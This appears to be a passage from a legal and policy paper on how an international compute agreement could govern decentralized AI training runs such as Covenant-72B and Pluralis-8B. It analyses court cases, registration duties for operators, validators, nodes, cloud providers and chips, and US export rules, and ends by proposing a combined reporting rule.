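Training a model requires judgment. The people in charge of Covenant-72B noticed that progress was stalling and changed a setting. A contract that nobody could alter would have kept the old setting. A network that copied Tornado Cash and locked its rules permanently would lose the ability to make this kind of repair, at least until software could do it reliably.

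Hu and Rong place training at the far end of their scale, as "becoming fully decentralized", and cite Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-2. The records of those runs don't support so strong a description, because a company made the main decisions about Covenant-72B and only trusted central machines updated the model in INTELLECT-2. Hu and Rong's worry is more convincing as a forecast. They cite an earlier writer's "No-Off Problem", in which no single party could halt a collectively trained model. Covenant-72B came fairly close to that because every node held a full copy.

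Hu and Rong propose building limits into the software instead of giving orders to people. In a training network, the validator's software could stop selecting updates after a set number of rounds, and nodes that continued alone would lose their income. But participants could copy the code, remove the stopping rule and start again with another validator. Hu and Rong also recognize that such rules give their designers power over everyone else, and they require the rules to be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge.

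### Why the authorities could still be too late

The same features give governments less time than they had with blockchains. A financial regulator that takes two years to win a case can still prevent future trades, but in that time an AI training run may have ended and the model may have spread to thousands of computers. The problem would then resemble Tornado Cash, because nobody could recall the copies.

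The Ooki case took about eight and a half months from lawsuit to judgment, even though the defendant never appeared. In that time, a network as fast as Covenant AI's could perform about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the limit in the example. Samuels waited about 11 months just to learn that his case against Lido could continue. To stop a run in time, a government would need emergency powers or a rule requiring approval before training began.

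Hidden training nodes could also be harder to find than hidden cryptocurrency mines. A server with eight B200 chips draws at most about 14 kilowatts. Twenty such servers would draw less than 300 kilowatts and might be in 20 different buildings. China's inspectors could look for unusual electricity use, but that would reveal little about a single server in a commercial data center.

The Chinese ban also shows that a ban's effect depends heavily on what other countries do. If country A alone expelled its nodes from a run, the owners could rent chips in country B or ship their servers to a country outside the agreement. If all the important host states enforced a ban, training would be more vulnerable than Bitcoin, because advanced AI chips are scarce and few companies make them.

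### From a private defendant to a responsible state

None of these cases decided whether a country had broken international law. Orrick's ruling that Ooki DAO was an association allowed the CFTC to sue it, but did not make the United States responsible for the DAO's actions. Similarly, a court in state F could treat the participants in an oversized training run as partners, but F would still be responsible under the agreement only for its own conduct.

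If F's courts accepted reasoning like that in Orrick's or Chhabria's rulings, F would have trouble arguing, under a duty of reasonable effort, that it had nobody to act against because the network was leaderless. Even if no defendant appeared in court, F could order web hosts and domain registrars to cut off the operator's site.

These cases are less useful for deciding which government should act, because a ruling that a DAO can be sued in one country doesn't give it a nationality. Orrick relied on users, votes and advertising in the United States, and several countries could find similar links to the same network. In the six-state example, courts in all six states might claim authority, and each government could then wait for another to act first.

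China's experience suggests how a tribunal might treat a host state that tried and failed to shut down a network. A government that closed every large site it could find might well have met a duty to make reasonable efforts, even if hidden nodes remained, but it would have breached a duty to guarantee that none did. This is a serious objection to requiring a guarantee, because China has unusually strong control over its industry and electricity supply and still appears to have hosted about a fifth of the world's mining after its ban. A court might not accept this estimate, though, because a state could argue that the internet addresses behind it were misleading.

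The Tornado Cash ruling shows that governments' existing powers may not be enough. The Treasury believed that it could sanction the contracts, but more than two years later a court ruled that the statute didn't give it that power. Under the law of treaties, a state can't use gaps in its own law to excuse a breach. If F's courts struck down an order to stop a training run because no statute authorized it, F could still be responsible to the other parties. Before its obligations under the agreement began, F would need to pass a law that lets it halt training, bind the operator, and cut off storage and payments.

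## Registration duties that could identify an answerable state

Even with such a law, F can act only against a run it knows about. A registration duty would help by requiring someone to declare a node, a run or a service to an authority, which ties the activity to a named person and a state. The state would then have to keep a register, pursue people who fail to register and act on what others file, and other governments could check whether it did. Registration alone would not make private training the state's own act.

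Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and five require reports on how owners use their compute. Only two would make compute providers check who their customers are, and only two would license developers or users.

In an open training run, the duty could fall on any of five registrants:

| Registrant | Trigger | Facts filed | State that receives them |
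|---|---|---|---|
| Node owner | Joining a run with more than 16 H100-equivalents | Name, location, chips, hours worked, run number | Host state |
| Run operator | Planning a run above 10^22 FLOP | Name, model size, amount of text, who can change the settings | Operator's home state |
| Admission service or validator | Admitting or scoring nodes in such a run | Each node's country and hours, work accepted and rejected | Home state of whoever controls the service |
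| Intermediary, such as a cloud company | A customer passing a set level of use or payment | Customer's verified identity and usage | State where the data center stands, or the company's home state |
| The chip, through its maker and owners | Manufacture, sale or relocation | Serial number, owner, location | Maker's state, then the state where the chip is |

The two numbers are the monitoring thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

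### Owners of large nodes

Host states are well placed to register node owners because they can inspect the machines. In the six-state example, a network with 24 active servers would produce about seven filings in A, six in B, five in C, four in D, two in E and none in F. A host state would be in breach if it kept no register or never looked for owners who had failed to file. A careful state would not be in breach just because one owner lied successfully, unless it had guaranteed a complete register under the agreement.

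The host states could add their chip-hours together without double counting if only one party reported each machine. A customer and a cloud company might both report the same rented server, so filings should include the machine's serial number.

This register would have covered Covenant-72B well, since a single standard node exceeded the threshold. It would have missed nearly all of Pluralis-8B's contributors, who averaged fewer than two nodes each, most with cards well below an H100's capacity. A threshold low enough to include them would have led to about 32 notices a day as nodes joined and left.

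Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could avoid registration rules based only on cluster size by dispersing their hardware. To counter this, Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

### The run operator

An operator can describe the whole run in one filing before any node joins. The operator's home state can then estimate the total computation from the model's size and the amount of training text, without adding up each country's share. Double counting would arise only if two people registered the same run, for example after a change of leadership. A permanent number for each run would prevent this double counting.

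In the example, F would receive a plan for a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP and would have to refuse it. If F had no register, or accepted the plan, it would be in breach before training started. Under a duty to prevent oversized runs, it would not be in breach until around day 145.

Covenant AI and Pluralis could both have completed such a form, since each chose its own model and data. The operator would also have to report changes, because plans can shift during training, as Covenant AI's schedule did.

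The EU's AI Act already identifies a responsible party in a similar way, by placing duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission published guidelines on the terms "provider" and "general-purpose AI model" in July 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the guidelines cover models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video.

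When a consortium develops a model, the coordinator may be the provider, depending on the case, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*. Someone who uploads a model to an online repository can also be a provider. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models are not binding, but the Commission will use them in enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

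Covenant-72B is above the 10^23 FLOP threshold, and Covenant AI appears to be its provider because it coordinated the work and released the model. The model's open license might exempt Covenant AI from some duties, since the European Commission allows exemptions for open-source models that meet transparency conditions. Pluralis-8B is below the threshold.

A compute agreement could borrow the idea of a coordinator but would need to apply it earlier, because most of a provider's duties depend on placing the model on the market, which normally happens after training. An international agreement would also need to identify a state that must answer to other states, whereas the European test identifies a company that must answer to regulators.

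Registering operators would miss a run whose operator hid, was based outside the agreement or had handed control to participants who never replaced it.

### Admission services and validators

The software that admits or scores nodes often holds the most information about a network. In Pluralis-8B, the Authorizer kept a database of contributors' accounts, with each node's description, role and recent activity, and another program added up the FLOP that nodes contributed. According to *Agora*, the operator could change the admission rules during the run, so asking each contributor for a country would probably have been a small addition.

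The validator in Covenant-72B had less information about who took part. It could have reported how much work it accepted and rejected, but it identified participants by blockchain identities, which can change owners. To attribute shares of the run to host states, it would have needed each node to declare its location.

Networks may find it hard to operate without a validator. In a 2025 paper on scoring nodes, Lidin and colleagues report letting participants' copies of the model drift partly away from the validator's. This caused significant problems because the researchers could no longer tell whether a difference in prediction error came from a node's work or from the drift. A network that scores nodes this way therefore needs a shared reference model and somebody to compare each contribution with it.

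But several validators, perhaps in different countries, could do that job. If three of them each reported the whole run in the six-state example, adding their figures would give 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^24. Every filing would need the run number and the nodes' public keys so that governments could merge the lists.

The home state would be in breach if it let an unregistered service keep admitting nodes. If a smart contract admits the nodes, the duty to register should fall on whoever launched it or can change it. If nobody can change the contract and its creator is unknown, there would be no one to register.

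### Cloud companies and other intermediaries

In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 directed the US Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 built on this in October 2023, again calling for identity checks (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). It also set up reporting for computing clusters with very fast internal networks and speeds above 10^20 operations per second. That threshold is about 280 times the combined rated speed of the 160 chips in a typical round of Covenant-72B. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

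Customer checks can cover a corporate customer's real owners, its key staff and the purpose of the computing. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, as Ansari describes it, would have cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for one cloud company. However, a customer who is refused can go to another company or divide the work among several.

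An open network divides its work by design. In the six-state example, a node with eight chips would run for 289 days and use about 55,000 chip-hours. Each node owner would therefore use only a tenth of the roughly 557,000 chip-hours needed to reach the limit at the network's speed, and would not trigger a company's warning set at half the limit. Kryś and colleagues conclude that such divided runs will be difficult to detect unless cloud companies share information, and that work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

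A run number would help here too, because customers could declare which run they were joining. The state where the data center is located would receive the report and would be in breach if it let companies rent out large amounts of compute without checking their customers.

Storage companies and token exchanges hold different evidence about who took part in a training run. Cloudflare could have linked accounts to Covenant-72B's uploads, and an exchange might know who sold tokens earned in the run. Governments should use these records to identify people but not to calculate total compute, since a single node could appear in the records of a cloud company, a storage company and an exchange, and be counted more than once.

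Intermediaries would miss owners who use their own machines and earn no tokens, which probably describes many of the gaming-card owners in Pluralis-8B. About 22 percent of its contributors' nodes used L40S data-center cards, but someone renting a single card would fall below any reasonable threshold.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

The United States has gone further for customers from certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. It reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

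A rule in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that position. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop people from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips within a country if:

- the person supplying the chips knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power,
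- the amount exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), and
- the computing power is for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The 160 chips in a typical Covenant-72B round total about 5.8 million, or 48 percent of the threshold. Using the speeds in *Agora*, Pluralis-8B's pooled chips total about 640,000, or 5 percent. On these figures, neither network would have needed a license, even if its operator had been Chinese.

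A compute agreement could use two features of the rule. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities connected so that they share resources and work as a unified whole. It also traces a company's ownership up to the ultimate parent, so an operator could not avoid the headquarters test just by opening a subsidiary in another country.

Another reason the rule fits open networks poorly is that it assumes a customer, while node owners in an open run may be working for a company, for token holders or for themselves. If a Chinese company directed the run, BIS could argue that the compute was "for" that company, but this would be harder to argue if the company never paid for the compute or controlled the machines. The rule also depends on what the chip supplier knows, and a supplier may know nothing about a run that starts a year after the sale.

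An earlier American rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), comes closer to a customer register. It allows case-by-case review of some chip exports to China and Macau. Exporters must have customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). They must also give BIS lists of certain remote cloud users from Macau and seven countries, including China and Russia, as Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports. The lists go only to the United States, which would have to share them before they could help other parties to a compute agreement.

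### The chip itself

A chip register would start at the factory, because governments have few companies to watch there. TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. Each chip has one serial number and is in one place at a time, so governments can add up national totals without counting any chip twice.

The register would show capacity and ownership but not how anyone used the chips. In the six-state example, it would list about 56 chips in seven servers in A and 16 in two servers in E, but it would not link them to the same run or to F. The host state would be in breach if it failed to record chips arriving on its territory, and the maker's state would be in breach if it let unregistered chips leave the factory.

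Existing chips leave a large gap in registration. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. A register of AI accelerators could have covered Covenant-72B's B200s, but would have left out many of the cards in Pluralis-8B, because 55 percent of the contributors' nodes used one of two models of gaming card.

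Future chips might count their own operations. One design described by Ansari places thousands of security blocks on a chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In another design, a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip, which would also prevent double counting.

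Neither design is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature. Even if work began now, enough chips would not have it until around 2032 to 2034. H100s already have counters for their operations, but these are designed for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on people to report what their chips are doing.

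### A combined rule

Each register covers gaps in the others. The operator knows the plan, the validator knows who took part, and the host state can reach the machines. The following rule combines them and sets the reporting threshold at 1 percent of the compute limit, which is 10^22 FLOP in the example:

1. Before starting a run above the reporting threshold, the operator registers it in the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. That state issues a run number and refuses any plan above the limit. The operator must get approval before making the run larger.
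2. The operator's admission service or validator asks every node for its country and a way to contact its owner. Each week it sends the registering state the text processed, the work rejected and the chip-hours from each country.
3. Anyone who joins with more than 16 H100-equivalents also registers with the host state. Smaller contributors file nothing with a government.
4. Cloud and GPU-rental companies verify large customers and record their run numbers. Storage companies and token exchanges provide records when a government asks for them under its own law.
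5. The registering state calculates the run's total once, including rejected work, and divides it among the host states by chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of the chips. It sends each host state its share.
6. If a run has no registration, any party may notify the others. Within seven days, each host state must suspend the nodes it can find. The home state of whoever directs the run must register it or shut it down.
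7. If nobody can identify that person, the state with the largest known share of the compute becomes the default state. It must investigate, collect records from the other parties and report to them every week. If the agreement's technical body cannot tell which share is largest, it chooses the default state.

A state would breach the rule if it failed to set up its register, pass on information, refuse an oversized plan or act on a notice. Because these are the state's own failures, a claimant would not need to show that the state controlled the training run or that the run exceeded the limit. The state would only have to make reasonable efforts to find hidden nodes.

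Dividing a single total avoids most double counting. Suppose cloud customers run all the nodes in A, and the customers, the cloud companies and the validator each report the same 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding their filings would give 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but under the rule A's share remains 0.6 × 10^24, and the other filings serve as checks.

A run's total compute should be calculated from the operations it performed, because chips' rated speeds overstate it. Covenant-72B's chips ran at about 22 percent of their rated speed. An official who multiplied its chip-hours by the rated speed would get about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit, even though the run used less than half the limit.

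### Testing the combined rule

| Case | Who files | Answerable state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, the validator and the owners of large nodes | Covenant AI's home state; host states for the nodes | Lawful |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | Pluralis's home state | Lawful; contributors file nothing with a government |
| Six states, honest operator | Operator | F | F refuses the plan |
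| Six states, secret extension | Operator, validator and node owners | F, then A to E if they ignore its warning | Weekly reports reveal the extension |
| Six states, nobody registers | Nobody | F if someone identifies the operator, otherwise A; all hosts must suspend nodes | Depends on when someone notices |
| Operator and nodes all outside the agreement | Nobody | None | Not covered |

The secret extension shows why reports should be weekly. An operator registers a run of 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP and continues past that total on day 116. F would learn of this by about day 123, about three weeks before the run reached the limit. With monthly reports, F might not find out until day 146, which is too late. A dishonest validator could understate the text processed, so F would need to compare the validator's reports with chip-hour figures from the host states.

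If nobody registers, another party must notice the run by about day 138 for the seven-day deadline to work. A network ten times as fast would reach the limit in about two weeks, leaving a week to notice it. For faster networks, governments would have to watch public announcements and suspend nodes almost immediately.

Making the largest host the default state also gives states a reason not to look closely for nodes. If A hosts 30 percent of the compute and B hosts 25 percent, the role falls to A. The rule weakens this incentive because every host must suspend its nodes anyway, and the default state must investigate but does not become liable for the whole run. A should be able to transfer the role only by showing that another state hosts more. The rule is still better than the registration rule for space objects, which has no tiebreaker.

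Under the rule, people planning a new run on Covenant AI's old subnet would need a new registration, possibly in another state. If they continued an existing run instead, they would keep its registration number, and the change of operator would not reset its total.

### Objections to registration

Developers of open networks make a serious case for them. Lidin and colleagues argue that the largest training runs are open mainly to organizations that can afford huge data centers, and that pooling cheaper computers over the internet lets more people take part. In *Agora*, Avraham and colleagues make a similar argument about GPUs owned by universities, independent researchers and individuals. They want contributors to own the finished model collectively, with no participant able to extract all of it, so that its value stays in the network and pays for further training.

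Kryś and colleagues see potential benefits too. Cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few companies. Decentralized training could also use private data without moving it to a central company or across a border. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall.

If governments used registration to favor large AI companies, it could weaken decentralized networks as a counterweight to those companies. Under the combined rule, a state could refuse a complete filing only when the plan exceeded the limit, and the same thresholds would apply to companies' data centers. An operator should also be able to appeal to the agreement's technical body, since some governments would be tempted to delay a network they disliked.

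Inspection rules, such as the on-site approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues, threaten open networks more than registration does. If governments licensed only training runs that inspectors could visit, they would leave large-scale training to the companies that the networks' developers hope to challenge.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with registration. A public list of people with valuable GPUs would attract thieves, and a participant in an authoritarian country might have good reason to stay anonymous. The combined rule needs no public list or access to training data, and it leaves small contributors' contact details with the admission service. But a government could demand those details, and a participant known only by a blockchain identity would lose some anonymity. Deleting the details a set time after the run would limit the harm, though any agreement that makes people answerable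 for their nodes will reduce their privacy somewhat.

Even a small burden may discourage volunteers. Among people who asked to join Pluralis-8B and never got in, half gave up within eight minutes, and a quarter tried only once. They were giving up on a full network rather than on paperwork, but this still suggests a government form would drive many away. Adding two questions to software that already requires every node to log in seems tolerable. The owner of a server with eight B200s can reasonably do more paperwork, as companies with expensive equipment already do for tax and insurance.

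Pluralis has published Agora's code, and under the combined rule anyone could do the same without registering. The duty begins when someone plans or directs a run. This limit matters because some developers would object that publishing code is protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though the code's practical function affects how far the government may regulate it. The combined rule is also less open to this objection than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would require states to report a run's code and data. The combined rule requires only the facts needed to measure the run and find those responsible.

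The last objection is that these networks are too small to matter. Covenant-72B, the largest permissionless run, scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It was therefore almost three years behind on this measure. Kryś and colleagues accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays far behind and society can develop adequate defenses.

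How persuasive this is depends on the limit. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the 1 percent threshold would be 10^25, and neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B would have to register. With a limit of 10^24, training Covenant-72B would have used almost half the permitted compute, and these networks have been growing quickly. Larger models may also suit these networks better. *Agora* calculates that doubling a model's width halves the bandwidth needed per unit of computation, because computation grows faster than the data that nodes exchange.

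Only a handful of known organizations now direct large open training runs, so registering them would take little effort. Introducing a registration duty would be much harder after hundreds of groups had learned to train this way.
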